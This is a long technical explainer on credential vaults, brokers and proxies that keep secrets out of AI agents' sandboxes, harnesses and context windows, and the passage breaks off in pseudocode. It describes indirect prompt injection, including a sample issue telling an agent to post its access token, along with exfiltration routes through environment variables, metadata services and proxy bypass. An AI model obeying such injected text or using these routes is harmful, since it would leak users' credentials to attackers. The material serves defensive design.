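# Keeping a credential vault out of reach of AI models: designs, tests and audit checks

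## Credentials, vaults and what an AI agent can read

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools that read files, run commands and send requests to other services. Many of those services, such as code hosts, mail servers and databases, require the agent to log in. A credential vault stores the passwords, keys and tokens for these logins and decides which programs may fetch them. Engineers who keep the vault out of a model's reach want the agent's authenticated requests to go through without the model, or the code it writes, being able to read the secrets those requests use.

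A language model can take any text it receives and repeat it to a user, write it to a file or send it to an internet address that an attacker chose. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) treats the common habit of pasting a key into a chat as a breach of a security boundary. The key moves from storage designed to keep it secret into conversation histories, logs and memory stores, which are designed to retain and retrieve information.

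### Credentials and bearer tokens

A credential is any value that proves identity to a service. A "raw" credential is the usable value itself rather than its name or a stand-in for it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the credentials found in add-on packages for AI agents into nine types, including API keys, OAuth tokens, database connection strings, SSH private keys and cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases.

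A copy of a bearer token works as well as the original. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in every way that any other holder can, without proving anything further. A program puts the token in the "Authorization" line of its request, and the service accepts the request if the token is valid, whether the sender is the owner's own software or somebody who found the token in a log file. The token's scope, which is the set of actions it permits, and its lifetime limit the damage. The standard's sample response gives an access token a lifetime of 3,600 seconds, but it also contains a refresh token for obtaining new access tokens, so someone who copies both can keep access for much longer than an hour.

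Having a request made with a credential is different from holding the credential. SSH, the usual tool for logging in to remote computers, relies on this distinction. IETF's *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* specifies a key-holding program (called an "agent", though it involves no AI) that performs operations with its private keys at other programs' request. This lets a remote machine use the keys without being directly exposed to them. GitHub's *Using SSH agent forwarding* compares the arrangement to asking a friend to type in their password so that you can use their computer. You could do harm while logged in, but you could not log in again later, log in from another country or sell the password. Similarly, an attacker who can only get an agent to send requests depends on a program that the owner controls, and that program can refuse a request, record it or stop answering.

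### The parts of an agent system

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Ring-0 by Default* that a language model in isolation only turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next one. (A token here is a fragment of text, not a login token.) The software around the model carries out anything that looks like an action.

Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* divides the company's hosted agent service into three parts. The harness is the loop that calls the model and passes on its tool calls. The sandbox is the confined environment that runs the model's code and holds its files. The session is an append-only log of everything that happened. Tools are the functions an agent uses to interact with the outside world. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates tools that retrieve information, such as a file reader, from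 tools that change something, such as a command shell or a mail sender. An AI instance is one running copy of the model with its context and tools, and a service may run thousands at once.

A system with a vault also has a broker, which sits between the agent and the outside service. The broker fetches the right credential from the vault and attaches it to the agent's request. The agent therefore needs at most a session token, which identifies its session to the broker and which the outside service would not accept.

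Here, *data plane* means the processes that handle the content of a task: the sandbox, its files and the tools that run in it. *Service plane* means the processes that run the agent service: the harness, the scheduler, the session store and the logging. The two overlap somewhat, since the harness passes task text to the model and the session store keeps it. The vault and the broker belong to neither plane. Usage of both terms varies. Redpanda, a software vendor, uses "data plane" in its documentation for the part of its AI gateway that receives and routes requests, which would count as service plane here. Solace's *Platform Service* separates a control plane from the runtime workloads, which include both the executor that runs the agent and the runtime for its tools.

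### Where a raw credential can turn up

A model, or code that a model has written, can meet a raw credential in at least seven places.

| Place | How the credential gets there | What can read it there |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | A user pastes it into the chat, or a developer writes it into a prompt or a tool definition | The model, directly |
| Environment variables | The operator sets it when the sandbox starts | Programs that inherit the variables |
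| Files | It sits in configuration files, shell history, temporary files or Git settings | Any code with permission to open the file |
| Process memory | A running program loads it in order to use it | That program, and others with enough privilege on the same machine |
| Tool output | A script prints it, or an error message or service response contains it | The model, once the harness passes the output on |
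| Logs | The harness or a service records calls, results and web addresses | Anyone, and any program, with access to the logs |
| Cloud metadata service | The cloud provider issues it to the machine on request | Any code that can reach the service's address |

The model sees a credential directly only when it is in the context window or tool output. Code has to fetch it from the other places first, which is a small obstacle for an agent that can run code. Chen and colleagues describe the usual arrangement on developers' machines as ambient authority. A skill, which is a package of written instructions and scripts that extends an agent, inherits every privilege of its host program, and nobody authorises its access to each credential separately.

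Credentials can also move from one of these places to another. One skill that Chen and colleagues examined, a connector for Google Workspace, printed its access and refresh tokens to standard output, the stream where command-line programs write their results. In an agent system, the harness captures that stream and places it in the model's context, so a request to see the tokens is enough to get them. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) contrasts this with a traditional log file, which an attacker can read only with access to the file system, although the same study found that actual leaks of this kind were rare. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the session as a record of every model call, tool call and result, so a printed token would remain there even after the harness had trimmed it from the model's context.

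Credentials can end up in logs even if no tool prints them. Jones and Hardt warn against putting a bearer token in a web address, because servers are very likely to log the address with the token in it. Command-line arguments carry a similar risk. Chen and colleagues point out that other processes on the same machine can read them and that some agent frameworks log them.

Cloud providers run a metadata service at a fixed internal address, where a program on a rented machine can request a short-lived credential that represents the machine itself. An agent in a sandbox with no secret in any file or variable may therefore still be able to get a credential with one web request, which is why Kenney and colleagues also probed the Google and Amazon metadata services in their tests.

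### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose a software team has connected an agent to its code host, and a developer asks it to deal with a new issue. The agent reads the issue, finds the bug, writes a fix, pushes it to a new branch and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change. The last two steps require a token that the code host accepts. But outsiders can also file issues, and the outsider who filed this one ended it by telling any automated assistant to print its access token and post it as a comment, "for verification".

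That paragraph is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model reading it follow an outsider's instructions. Kim and colleagues call an injection direct when the attacker controls part of the user's own input, and indirect when the attacker plants the text in a web page or document that the agent will later retrieve, as here. Their survey lists the use of prompt injection to reach private GitHub repositories among recent incidents. The attack works because the developer's request, the issue text and the output of every tool reach the model in one stream of text, and according to Li and colleagues, the model cannot tell them apart.

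Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that has authority and is led to use it on behalf of someone who doesn't. Li and colleagues regard indirect prompt injection as a confused deputy in the original sense, since the agent holds the user's authority and untrusted input induces the agent to exercise it. Whoever wrote the issue may want the token itself, or may only want the agent to do something with it, such as copy a private file into a public pull request. A vault that hides the token prevents only the first of these attacks.

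### From introduction to persistence

Kenney and colleagues divide the exposure of a credential into five stages. The example goes through all five if the operator has put the token in the sandbox, which is the easy option.

1. Introduction: a reusable secret enters a message, a prompt, a source file or a configuration. Here the operator sets the code host's token as an environment variable.
2. Propagation: the context, the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages duplicate it. The agent runs a diagnostic command that lists all variables, and the token is now in the context and the session log.
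3. Trigger: something asks for disclosure or misuse. In the example it is the issue text, though the authors also count ordinary model error, which needs no attacker.
4. Execution: the token authorises whatever its scope permits, which may include reading, writing, deleting or publishing.
5. Persistence: a long-lived bearer token goes on working outside the agent and the session. The author of the issue can use it from another machine until it expires or somebody revokes it.

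Custody, which means keeping the raw value in a vault and away from the agent, can remove the first two stages. The authors call them "eliminable by construction", because a credential that never enters the model's context or the agent's runtime cannot be copied from there. This holds only for credentials that are in the vault. A user can still paste a key into the chat, and a repository may contain one that a developer forgot, so the authors recommend separately detecting and blocking text that looks like a credential.

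Custody alone cannot prevent the fourth and fifth stages, because an agent that holds no secret can still invoke an authorised, destructive operation. The third stage falls into neither group, but the paper's threat ratings help in assessing it. The paper scores eight threats before and after a vault is added, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt drops from 25 to 4, but indirect prompt injection drops only from 25 to 12, and a connection with excessive privileges only from 20 to 15. These scores are expert judgements rather than measurements, and the experts work for Corvic AI, the company whose vault they assessed, so the order of the threats is more reliable than the size of the drops.

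Their score for the replay of long-lived tokens falls from 20 to 8, although custody does not address that stage. This is probably because an agent cannot leak a token it never had. A token that escapes by another route, such as from the vault itself, remains as useful to a thief as before until it expires or is revoked.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enough

A much easier remedy would be to add a line to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, telling it never to reveal a token. A good test for this idea comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. It dealt with shared computers on which a malicious user already had a legitimate account, so keeping outsiders off the machine did not help. The report proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach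 data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. It set three conditions for this mechanism.

The mechanism must always run, so that nobody can bypass it. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same conditions. The mechanism must also be tamperproof. It must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. Anderson applied this last condition to GCOS III, an operating system of the time, and found its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions far too many. Anderson also did not accept attack exercises as a substitute for analysis, because the security of a system is still unknown after a team of testers fails to break in.

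Li and colleagues argue that a rule in a prompt meets none of the three conditions. The model may not follow the rule, which amounts to a bypass. The rule is also in the same input as the text it is meant to control, so in the running example the issue author's "print your token" can override the operator's "never reveal your token". And no one can verify the rule in advance, because its effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour is hard to inspect. In their comparison of defences, they rate training a model to rank the operator's instructions above other text as partly meeting the first condition and failing the other two.

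The check has to move out of the prompt, but Li and colleagues also found that this can fall short. In the three command-line coding agents they tested, the shell did not enforce a restriction that the file tool did, so a write that the file tool refused went through as a shell command. Using a second language model as the monitor has a different weakness, because the agent being monitored produces the text that the monitor judges. If an operator blocks the agent in the example from posting its token in a comment, any command the agent runs can still send the token out another way as long as the raw value is in an environment variable.

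## Separating the vault from the sandbox and from the service that runs the model

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that its hosted agent service first ran the session log, the harness and the sandbox in a single container, a packaged environment with its own view of files and processes. This was easy to build because the parts shared a file system and needed no interfaces between them. But the code that the model wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". An attacker who got the credentials that way could start new sessions without the original session's restrictions and give them work.

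The engineers decided to make the tokens unreachable from the sandbox rather than rely on limiting what each token can do. An operator who issues a limited token assumes that the model cannot do much harm with it, and that assumption becomes less safe as models improve.

In the new layout, the harness runs outside the container and calls it like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. The session log is separate from both. For tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services, a proxy acts as the broker. It accepts a token tied to the session, and the harness never has access to the credential.

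Git repositories work differently. The service uses a repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox during set-up, then "wires" the token into the local Git remote so that the agent can push and pull without handling it. A Git remote is an address that Git normally stores in a configuration file inside the repository, so if the address included the token, any code in the sandbox could read it. Anthropic does not explain how its wiring avoids this, although in June 2026 it listed tokens for GitHub repositories among those in the separate vault. Anyone copying the design should first check whether code in the sandbox can read the token.

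Security was only one reason for the change. Previously, when a container failed, the whole session was lost, and engineers looking for the fault had to open a shell in an environment that often held user data. The split also cut the median wait for the first output by roughly 60 per cent, because the model could start without waiting for a container. Anthropic published no results from attempts to steal a token, so its post is evidence of the reasoning behind the design and its effect on speed, but not of how well it resists attack.

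OpenAI made the same argument in the same month. *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026), which introduced a new version of OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, told developers to design for prompt injection and attempted data theft, and to separate the harness from the sandbox so that credentials stay away from generated code. The toolkit does not require this separation. According to a post of the same title on OpenAI's developer forum, the harness and sandbox can run on the same machine or separately.

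### Why the harness should not hold credentials either

A token stored in the harness can be exposed even though the harness does not run the model's code. Every tool result and model output passes through the harness, including text that attackers wrote, and a bug in how it parses that text could give an attacker control of the process. The token could also leak if an error handler records a failed request with its "Authorization" line. The token would then be in the session log, and the harness may later read it back into the model's context.

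Giving the harness credentials would also put many customers' secrets at risk at once. Anthropic runs many interchangeable copies of its harness, and when one fails, a new copy can resume its session from the log. Each copy would therefore need permission to fetch the credentials for any session, so a fault in one copy could expose the credentials for all of them.

The harness also changes too often to protect credentials well. Anthropic's engineers once added context resets to their harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it neared its context limit, then found the resets useless with Claude Opus 4.5. Anderson's third condition for a reference monitor, that people can analyze and test it completely, is hard to meet for software that developers rework for each new model. A broker that only checks a session token, attaches a credential and forwards a request can stay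 small and change rarely.

Amazon Web Services says that anyone who passes the login check for its agent harness can access the full session in the virtual machine, including the tools configured there. If the harness held raw credentials, everyone with that access might be able to copy them.

An attacker who controls the harness can still do damage without the credentials for outside services. The harness holds a session token, so the attacker can ask the broker for authenticated calls while the session lasts. The harness also needs a key to authenticate to the model provider. Where to keep that key is a separate decision, though a broker can attach it in the same way as the other credentials.

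Customers who run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on their own machines usually have a different layout. In the set-ups that Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* compares, the harness runs inside the sandbox with the generated code, and a proxy outside adds the credentials. This also keeps raw credentials from the harness. But the generated code may be able to tamper with the harness, so the broker cannot rely on the harness's checks.

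### Where the broker can run

The broker holds raw credentials while it works, so how hard they are to steal depends on how well the broker is isolated from the agent. If the broker is a library in the same process as the agent's tools, it has no isolation, because any code running in that process can read the credentials from memory.

Running the broker as a separate process under the agent's user account adds little protection. Operating systems mainly protect users from one another, so any command the agent runs can open a file that is restricted to that account. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Their standard machine image still kept credentials in such files after two rounds of hardening. Debugging functions may also let one process read the memory of another under the same account. Giving the broker its own user account closes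 both routes, unless the attacker gains administrator rights or exploits a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system that enforces these rules.

Maiti proposes replacing this with a sidecar, a second container that runs beside the agent's container and acts as its broker. The design uses Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. The agent sends its requests to the sidecar at a local address. The sidecar gets its credentials from Kubernetes Secrets, a built-in store that controls access by a program's role. An attacker who takes over the agent's container can reach the sidecar's interface but cannot read the keys. The sidecar can also limit the rate, size and destination of requests.

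However, containers on one machine share its kernel, so an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw can get out of the agent's container and into the sidecar. Maiti therefore adds gVisor, software from Google that intercepts a container's requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself. Malicious code would have to defeat gVisor before it could attack the real kernel. Maiti puts the overhead at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection, which is small compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds a model takes to respond, and at 20 to 40 per cent for sequential file reads. Programs that open and close files heavily can run up to 10 to 200 times slower, according to Anthropic's guide.

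gVisor gives the sidecar less protection than it gives the host. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and gVisor normally provides one substitute kernel for a whole pod. An agent and a sidecar that talk over a local address are normally in the same pod. A flaw in the substitute kernel could then expose the sidecar even if the host remained secure.

Maiti's paper provides no evidence of how the sidecar performs in use. The abstract describes the architecture as deployed, but the hardening section lists it as the current migration target. The three generations of virtual machine images from the 90-day period had no such broker.

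A virtual machine provides a stronger boundary because it has its own kernel. An attacker who exploits that kernel still has to break the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on the host. Anthropic's guide describes a set-up using Firecracker, a minimal hypervisor that can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. The agent's virtual machine has no external network interface, and all its traffic goes through a virtual socket to a proxy on the host. An attacker who takes over the host also gets the proxy and its credentials.

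Running the broker on another machine removes that weakness. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* describes the company's broker, Agent Vault, as a dedicated service on its own host, because a broker on the agent's machine would share its kernel. An attacker who exploits the kernel on the agent's machine still has to break into the broker over the network, or steal the login of someone who administers both machines, to get the credentials. The separation adds a delay to each call, and an agent may make hundreds of calls in a row, so the broker should be close to the agent. It should also be reachable only from the agent's private network.

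The last option is to divide the parts between companies. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes self-hosted sandboxes, where the harness stays on Anthropic's infrastructure while the sandbox runs on the customer's machines or with a hosting provider. One provider, Vercel, attaches credentials in a firewall at the edge of its sandboxes, so an attacker who took over the harness's host would not get those credentials. But Vercel runs both the sandbox and the firewall, so an attacker with administrative control of Vercel might reach both.

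Customers who run their own sandbox may also have to run their own broker. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* says they can set up a proxy to replace placeholders with real secrets. OpenAI supplies placeholders only to sandboxes it hosts, so a developer who moves the work elsewhere may be tempted to put the raw key in an environment variable again.

According to Anthropic's guide, gVisor is often worth its overhead when an agent processes untrusted content or a system serves several customers. There is a good case for also putting the broker on a separate host when agents read text from strangers, because a single kernel flaw on a shared host would remove the vault's protection.

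### Who may do what with a credential

These boundaries don't help if the vault returns the raw credential to any program that requests it. The sandbox, harness, broker and administrator each need their own identity so the vault can apply different rules to each. The following policy fits the design.

| Identity | Enter a new credential | Use it | Read the raw value | Rotate it | Delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
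| Sandbox | No | Only through the broker, for its own session | No | No | No |
| Harness | No | Only through the broker, with a session token | No | No | No |
| Broker | No | Yes, for the session and service that match | Yes, for the length of a request | Only to renew an expiring OAuth token | No |
| Administrator | Yes | No | No | Yes, by entering a new value | Yes |

The policy denies reads by default. It names the one identity that may read a raw value, and the vault should refuse all others, including any program added later. An operator can test whether it does from inside the sandbox. The broker's own permission should be narrow too. Secureworks' *Connector Credential Storage and Access* describes an automation product whose service accounts can retrieve only the secrets that their roles allow. They keep a credential in memory for the action that needs it, then drop it, and they never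 log it.

Administrators do not need to read credentials to manage them. In both Anthropic's and OpenAI's vaults, an administrator can enter or replace a secret, but later requests for the record do not return it. An intruder with the administrator's login could therefore overwrite or delete stored credentials but not copy them. This protection starts only once the secret is in the vault. Before then, the administrator may have had it in a terminal or a source file, and OpenAI advises keeping it out of prompts, source files and logs.

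OpenAI divides access to its vaults into two permissions. One lets an application list and retrieve vaults and credential records, without their secrets. The other lets it create, update and delete them. These two permissions are enough for the table, but a larger team might want to let someone rotate credentials without being able to delete them, and the second permission does not allow that.

Write access can also expose a secret. Someone who could change the address attached to a stored credential could point it at their own server, and the broker would send the secret there. Anthropic prevents this for MCP credentials by fixing both the server address and the address for renewing OAuth tokens when an administrator creates the credential. OpenAI also keeps the server address fixed when an administrator replaces a secret. To use a different server, the administrator has to create a new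 credential, which requires the raw secret.

Changes in the vault do not always reach agents that are already running. Anthropic's service periodically looks up credentials again, so a running session picks up a rotation or deletion without a restart. In OpenAI's service, a new value for a sandbox credential reaches only new sessions. Deleting a credential there does not stop a running session or revoke the original token at the company that issued it. An operator who suspects a theft should therefore revoke the token with its issuer first, then update the vault.

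### How the broker proves its identity

The vault must verify that a request comes from the broker. If the broker identified itself with a password, the operator would have to store that password somewhere and decide which programs may read it, which is the problem the vault was supposed to solve. This is known as the first-secret problem.

The usual solution relies on the platform that started the broker. Kubernetes, for example, assigns each program a service account and can vouch for it:

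1. Kubernetes starts the broker and gives it a signed, short-lived token that names its service account.
2. The broker presents the token to the vault.
3. The vault verifies that the token is genuine and looks up what that account may do.
4. If the policy allows it, the vault returns the credential.

With this method, nobody has to choose, store or rotate a password. HashiCorp, which makes the widely used secrets manager Vault, demonstrated it with an application that lets employees query a database in ordinary language. The application logs in to Vault with its Kubernetes token and, for each chat session, receives a separate database login that expires after five minutes. Because the application reads that login itself, the demonstration solves the first-secret problem but does not keep the credential from the program that works with the model. HashiCorp does not consider the demonstration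 ready for production.

The platform's token is typically a bearer token, so any code that can read it can log in to the vault as the broker. If the broker runs as a sidecar in the agent's pod, Kubernetes by default puts the token in the agent's container too, because it assigns service accounts to whole pods. The operator has to turn this default off and give the token to the broker's container alone.

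Cloud identities create the same risk through the metadata service. AWS warns users of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for hosting agents, that any code in an agent's virtual machine can get the credentials of the execution role, the cloud identity the user assigned to the agent. Code can reach the metadata endpoint in every network mode, so blocking the sandbox's internet access does not prevent this. Agents that run on the customer's own Amazon machines also have the role's permissions, according to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*.

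Suppose the execution role can read the vault, perhaps because an engineer gave the whole project one role. A script in the sandbox could then request the role's credentials from the metadata endpoint and use them to fetch every secret the role can read. The script would never contact the broker, and the vault would log what looked like ordinary reads.

Narrowing the role for individual tasks gives only partial protection. AWS explains that the role's permissions apply to everything the agent does and that no runtime setting can reduce them for a single call. Developers can have the agent request temporary credentials with fewer permissions, but hostile code could still get the original role's credentials from the metadata endpoint.

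The safest sandbox therefore has no cloud identity at all. If it needs one, for instance to read input files from cloud storage, its role should not have access to the vault or its encryption keys, or be able to take on another role that does. Exceptions need care. Maiti's design restricts each kind of agent to a list of network destinations, and the list for security audit agents includes Google's metadata endpoint. Those agents also have remote access to every machine in the fleet, so an attacker could do more harm by taking over one of them than any other kind of agent.

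### Encryption keys, backups and emergency access

Vaults commonly use envelope encryption to protect credentials if someone steals the storage. The vault encrypts a credential with a data key, then has a separate key service encrypt the data key with a master key. The vault stores the encrypted credential and the encrypted data key together, while the master key stays in the key service. To read the credential, a program has to ask the key service to decrypt the data key, and the service can refuse. Anthropic encrypts the credentials in its vaults this way before storing them. Its proxy decrypts them only on demand, and retrieval also requires a signed request token.

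A thief who copies the database gets nothing usable without access to the key service. The encryption does not protect against an attacker who controls the broker, because the broker is allowed to have credentials decrypted.

Backups can undo this separation. If an operator keeps copies of the vault's database and the master key in the same storage account, a single stolen login exposes both. Old backups also contain credentials that an administrator has since deleted from the vault, which is another reason to revoke tokens with their issuer.

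Copies of a sandbox can also contain credentials. Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents* explains that credentials in Docker's cloud secret store stay outside the sandbox's file system. But signing in to a service from within the agent can write a credential to a file in the sandbox, and Docker's templates and snapshots can then include that file. Everyone who starts a sandbox from such a template may receive the credential. Docker tells users to sign out and remove these files before capturing or moving a sandbox. Anthropic's service also saves a sandbox's state when a session goes idle, so a credential left there could outlast the task.

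A person may need access that the normal policy denies, for example if the broker has failed and an urgent repair depends on a credential that nobody can quickly replace. Secureworks requires a review and several approvals before anyone can take on a role that can read credentials, and says it rarely grants this. Because several people must approve, one stolen login or one dishonest employee is not enough to gain access. The access should end after a fixed time, and the administrator should replace every credential the person could have read.

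Many emergencies do not require anyone to read a secret. An administrator who can get a new token from the issuer can enter it in the vault without seeing the old one. Operators should also plan access for debugging, or engineers will improvise their own, as Anthropic's did when they had to open a shell in the old container. Whoever gets emergency access should not be able to change the record of what they did. Maiti applies this rule to the fleet's audit agent, which can repair other machines but cannot modify or delete the cloud provider's log of its actions.

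### Keeping customers' credentials apart

A service with many customers also has to prevent one customer's agent from using another's credentials. If the broker picked the wrong credential, this could happen even though the agent never read it.

Anthropic's documentation recommends one vault for each end user. The developer's application names the vault when it starts a session, so the same agent can work for Alice in one session and for Bob in the next. Each session also has its own sandbox. The application is responsible for matching each user to the right vault, however. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warned that vaults belong to a workspace, and that anyone with an API key for the workspace can name any of them when starting a session. They cannot read Alice's token, but they can start an agent that uses it. Permission to start sessions therefore includes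 permission to use the credentials in those vaults. A company that wants a firm boundary between customers could give each customer its own workspace.

Default settings can widen access further. Docker's cloud secrets are available to all cloud sandboxes in an account unless the user sets a narrower scope. If a session in Anthropic's service has several vaults with a credential for the same server, the service uses the first match, so the order in which the vaults are listed can determine whose account the agent acts in. When several agents share a session, the vault's credentials apply to all of them. An agent that reads untrusted web pages should therefore not share a session with an agent that has access to a customer's mail if both can connect to the same mail server.

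The broker should identify the customer from the session token, which the service issued, and ignore any customer name or vault number in the request itself, because the agent writes the request and a prompt injection can change what it writes.

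## How an agent can use a credential it cannot read

An agent can make authenticated calls without holding the raw credential if a program outside its reach handles the step that requires it. That program can call the service itself, add the credential to outgoing requests, maintain access to a resource such as a repository, or sign data with a key that it never hands over. Where none of these works, an operator may give the agent a real, short-lived token with few permissions.

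### A tool proxy that makes the call

With a tool proxy, the model asks for an operation by name and the proxy carries it out. In the running example, the agent has pushed its fix and now has to open a pull request. Anthropic's hosted service would handle the call to GitHub's MCP server like this:

1. The developer's application starts a session and names a vault. It passes on only the vault's identifier, and the GitHub token stays in the vault.
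2. The model writes a tool call with the name of the tool, a title and a branch. The call contains no credential.
3. The harness sends the call to the proxy with the session token.
4. The proxy looks up the session, fetches the credential and sends the request to the MCP server. The proxy and the server are the only programs in the chain that handle the raw token.
5. The server's answer goes back through the proxy and the harness to the model.

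Origin binding happens in step 4. Anthropic stores each MCP credential under one server's address, so the model cannot send the GitHub token elsewhere by changing an argument. If no stored address matches, the proxy connects without a credential, and the call fails if the server requires a login. OpenAI matches credentials to servers the same way. It also lets the developer list the tools the agent may call, and its GitHub example allows only searching and reading issues.

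This pattern works with almost any protocol because the proxy is the client. It can sign requests, accept only a particular certificate, or log in to a database and run the query the model supplies. But somebody has to write a tool for each service, and programs that developers already use, such as Git, don't call that tool. Infisical cites this as a drawback of brokers that work only through MCP.

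The proxy should return the service's status and message, but never a copy of the request it sent. When the proxy renews an expired access token, the response contains at least one new credential. The proxy must store any new credential in the vault and keep it out of the tool result. Some tools, such as one that creates access tokens, normally return credentials. The operator should leave these tools off the agent's list because their output goes directly into the model's context.

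A proxy that retries a failed call might send the same email twice, because the connection can fail after the service has acted but before its answer arrives. The proxy should retry only reads, or calls that the service can detect as duplicates.

### An outbound proxy that adds the credential

An outbound proxy suits agents that use ordinary command-line programs and code libraries. These make their own web requests, and the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, adds the credential to each outgoing request.

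Many programs refuse to start unless they find something that looks like a credential, so designers often give them a placeholder. Schmid (2026), in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, gives GitHub's command-line program the token "dummy" and runs it in a sandbox for Google's Gemini agents. A proxy then replaces the "Authorization" header on requests to GitHub. In Docker's *Credentials*, a variable holds a value such as "proxy-managed" for the same reason.

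Other proxies add the secret to the request themselves, so they need no placeholder. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a proxy that lets a developer write a short function for each host, which adds a header with the secret to the sandbox's requests to that host. The function can choose the secret based on the sandbox's identifier, so two sandboxes can call the same host under different accounts. LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* describes a proxy that also adds headers to matching requests, and Anthropic describes Vercel's firewall as doing this at the network boundary. With the connector that Kenney and colleagues studied, the agent's code receives only the connector's identifier, and the vault adds the header to requests for the connector's declared host.

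Without a placeholder, the proxy authenticates every request to the host, including requests that a malicious package sends without a credential. A placeholder lets a program send either anonymous or authenticated requests, and lets the proxy support two credentials for the same host. But it offers little protection from hostile code, because any process can read the variable and use the placeholder.

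### How the proxy opens encrypted traffic

Web traffic normally travels over TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, and a proxy cannot change a header that it cannot read. It therefore has to stand in for the service:

1. A program in the sandbox starts a connection to api.github.com and gives that name in its opening message, which the proxy can read.
2. The proxy creates a certificate for api.github.com and signs it with its own certificate authority (CA), the key pair whose signature vouches for certificates.
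3. The program accepts the certificate because the operator has added this CA to the sandbox's list of trusted authorities.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, adds the credential and opens a second encrypted connection to the real GitHub. It must verify GitHub's certificate there, or it could give the token to an impostor.

The sandbox needs the CA's public certificate but must never receive its private key, because anyone with that key can impersonate any website to any machine that trusts the CA. Cloudflare limits the damage by creating a new CA for each sandbox and keeping its private key in a process outside the sandbox. Infisical designed a proxy to run on the same machine as the agent, and it never writes the private key to disk.

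Pluto Security (2026) examined Anthropic's hosted sandboxes from the inside and found certificates from a CA called "sandbox-egress-production TLS Inspection CA". The company inferred from the name that this CA outlasts a single session. It also pointed out that Anthropic can read everything that passes through the proxy. A customer who hard-codes a token in a request header therefore reveals it to Anthropic as well.

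Some programs keep their own list of trusted authorities and need a separate setting before they accept the proxy's CA. Certificate pinning is harder to deal with, because a program that pins accepts only a certificate or key its developers chose in advance and so rejects the proxy's substitute. The operator then has to change the program, use a tool proxy or give the program a real token. Some services also require a client certificate, which means the client has to prove during the connection's opening exchange that it holds a private key. The sandbox's exchange ends at the proxy, so the proxy has to hold the client's key and use it to authenticate to the service.

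### Closing every other way out

Operators usually direct traffic to the proxy by setting an environment variable such as HTTPS_PROXY. Well-behaved programs use this setting, but any code can ignore it. Code that bypasses the proxy would have only the placeholder, so it could not log in to GitHub directly. It could still send private source code to a stranger's server without leaving a trace in the proxy's log, or request a real credential from the cloud metadata service.

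*Secure Access Control for AI Agents* (Desai, 2026) describes how Onyx, which published the article, closes these routes in Craft, its open-source agent product. A firewall script in the sandbox drops all outbound traffic except connections to the proxy's address and port. It also blocks all outbound IPv6 traffic, which a rule written only for IPv4 would miss. The script checks its own rules before any user code runs. On Kubernetes, a cluster-level rule enforces the same limit, so code that gains administrator rights in the sandbox and turns off the firewall still has no direct route out.

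The proxy usually sits on the operator's network, so an agent could use it to reach systems that the sandbox cannot. Onyx's proxy refuses requests to private addresses, its own machine and metadata services.

A proxy that serves many sandboxes must also identify which one is calling. Desai says Onyx's proxy compares the source address with a list of running sandboxes and refuses unknown callers. In Anthropic's service, according to Pluto Security, each sandbox logs in to the proxy with a signed token that any process inside can read. The token lists the session's identifier and every host the sandbox may contact, so an attacker who reads it learns where to try sending data. But when the researchers used a token from a different container, the proxy refused it, so a thief would gain little by copying one.

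Anthropic's *How agent identity works* describes how the proxy handles each request from Claude Tag, an agent that works in Slack channels. If the destination matches an administrator's connection, the proxy attaches that connection's credential. If the destination is allowed but has no connection, the proxy forwards the request without a credential. It blocks all other requests.

### One request before and after the broker

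Suppose the agent in the running example opens its pull request through GitHub's web interface for programs instead of MCP. The operator has stored the real token in the vault and bound it to api.github.com. In the sandbox, the variable GITHUB_TOKEN contains only a placeholder, written here in the style of Infisical's Agent Vault. The agent's program reads the variable and sends this request:

```
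POST /repos/example-org/shop/pulls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer __github_token__
Content-Type: application/json

{"title": "Fix rounding in basket total",
 "head": "fix-412", "base": "main"}
```

The request goes to the broker, which identifies the sandbox, finds the rule for api.github.com and decrypts the real token into its memory. It sends GitHub the same request with one line changed:

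```
POST /repos/example-org/shop/pulls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer [real token from the vault]
Content-Type: application/json

{"title": "Fix rounding in basket total",
 "head": "fix-412", "base": "main"}
```

GitHub receives an ordinary authenticated call and returns the details of the new pull request. The broker passes them to the program in the sandbox, and the harness passes the program's output to the model. The harness handles the command and its output, but neither contains the token.

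The origin check decides whether the broker makes the substitution. In outline:

```
function handle(request, connection):
    secret = none
    session = session_for(connection)
    if session is unknown: block

    host = request.destination_host
    if request.host_header != host: block
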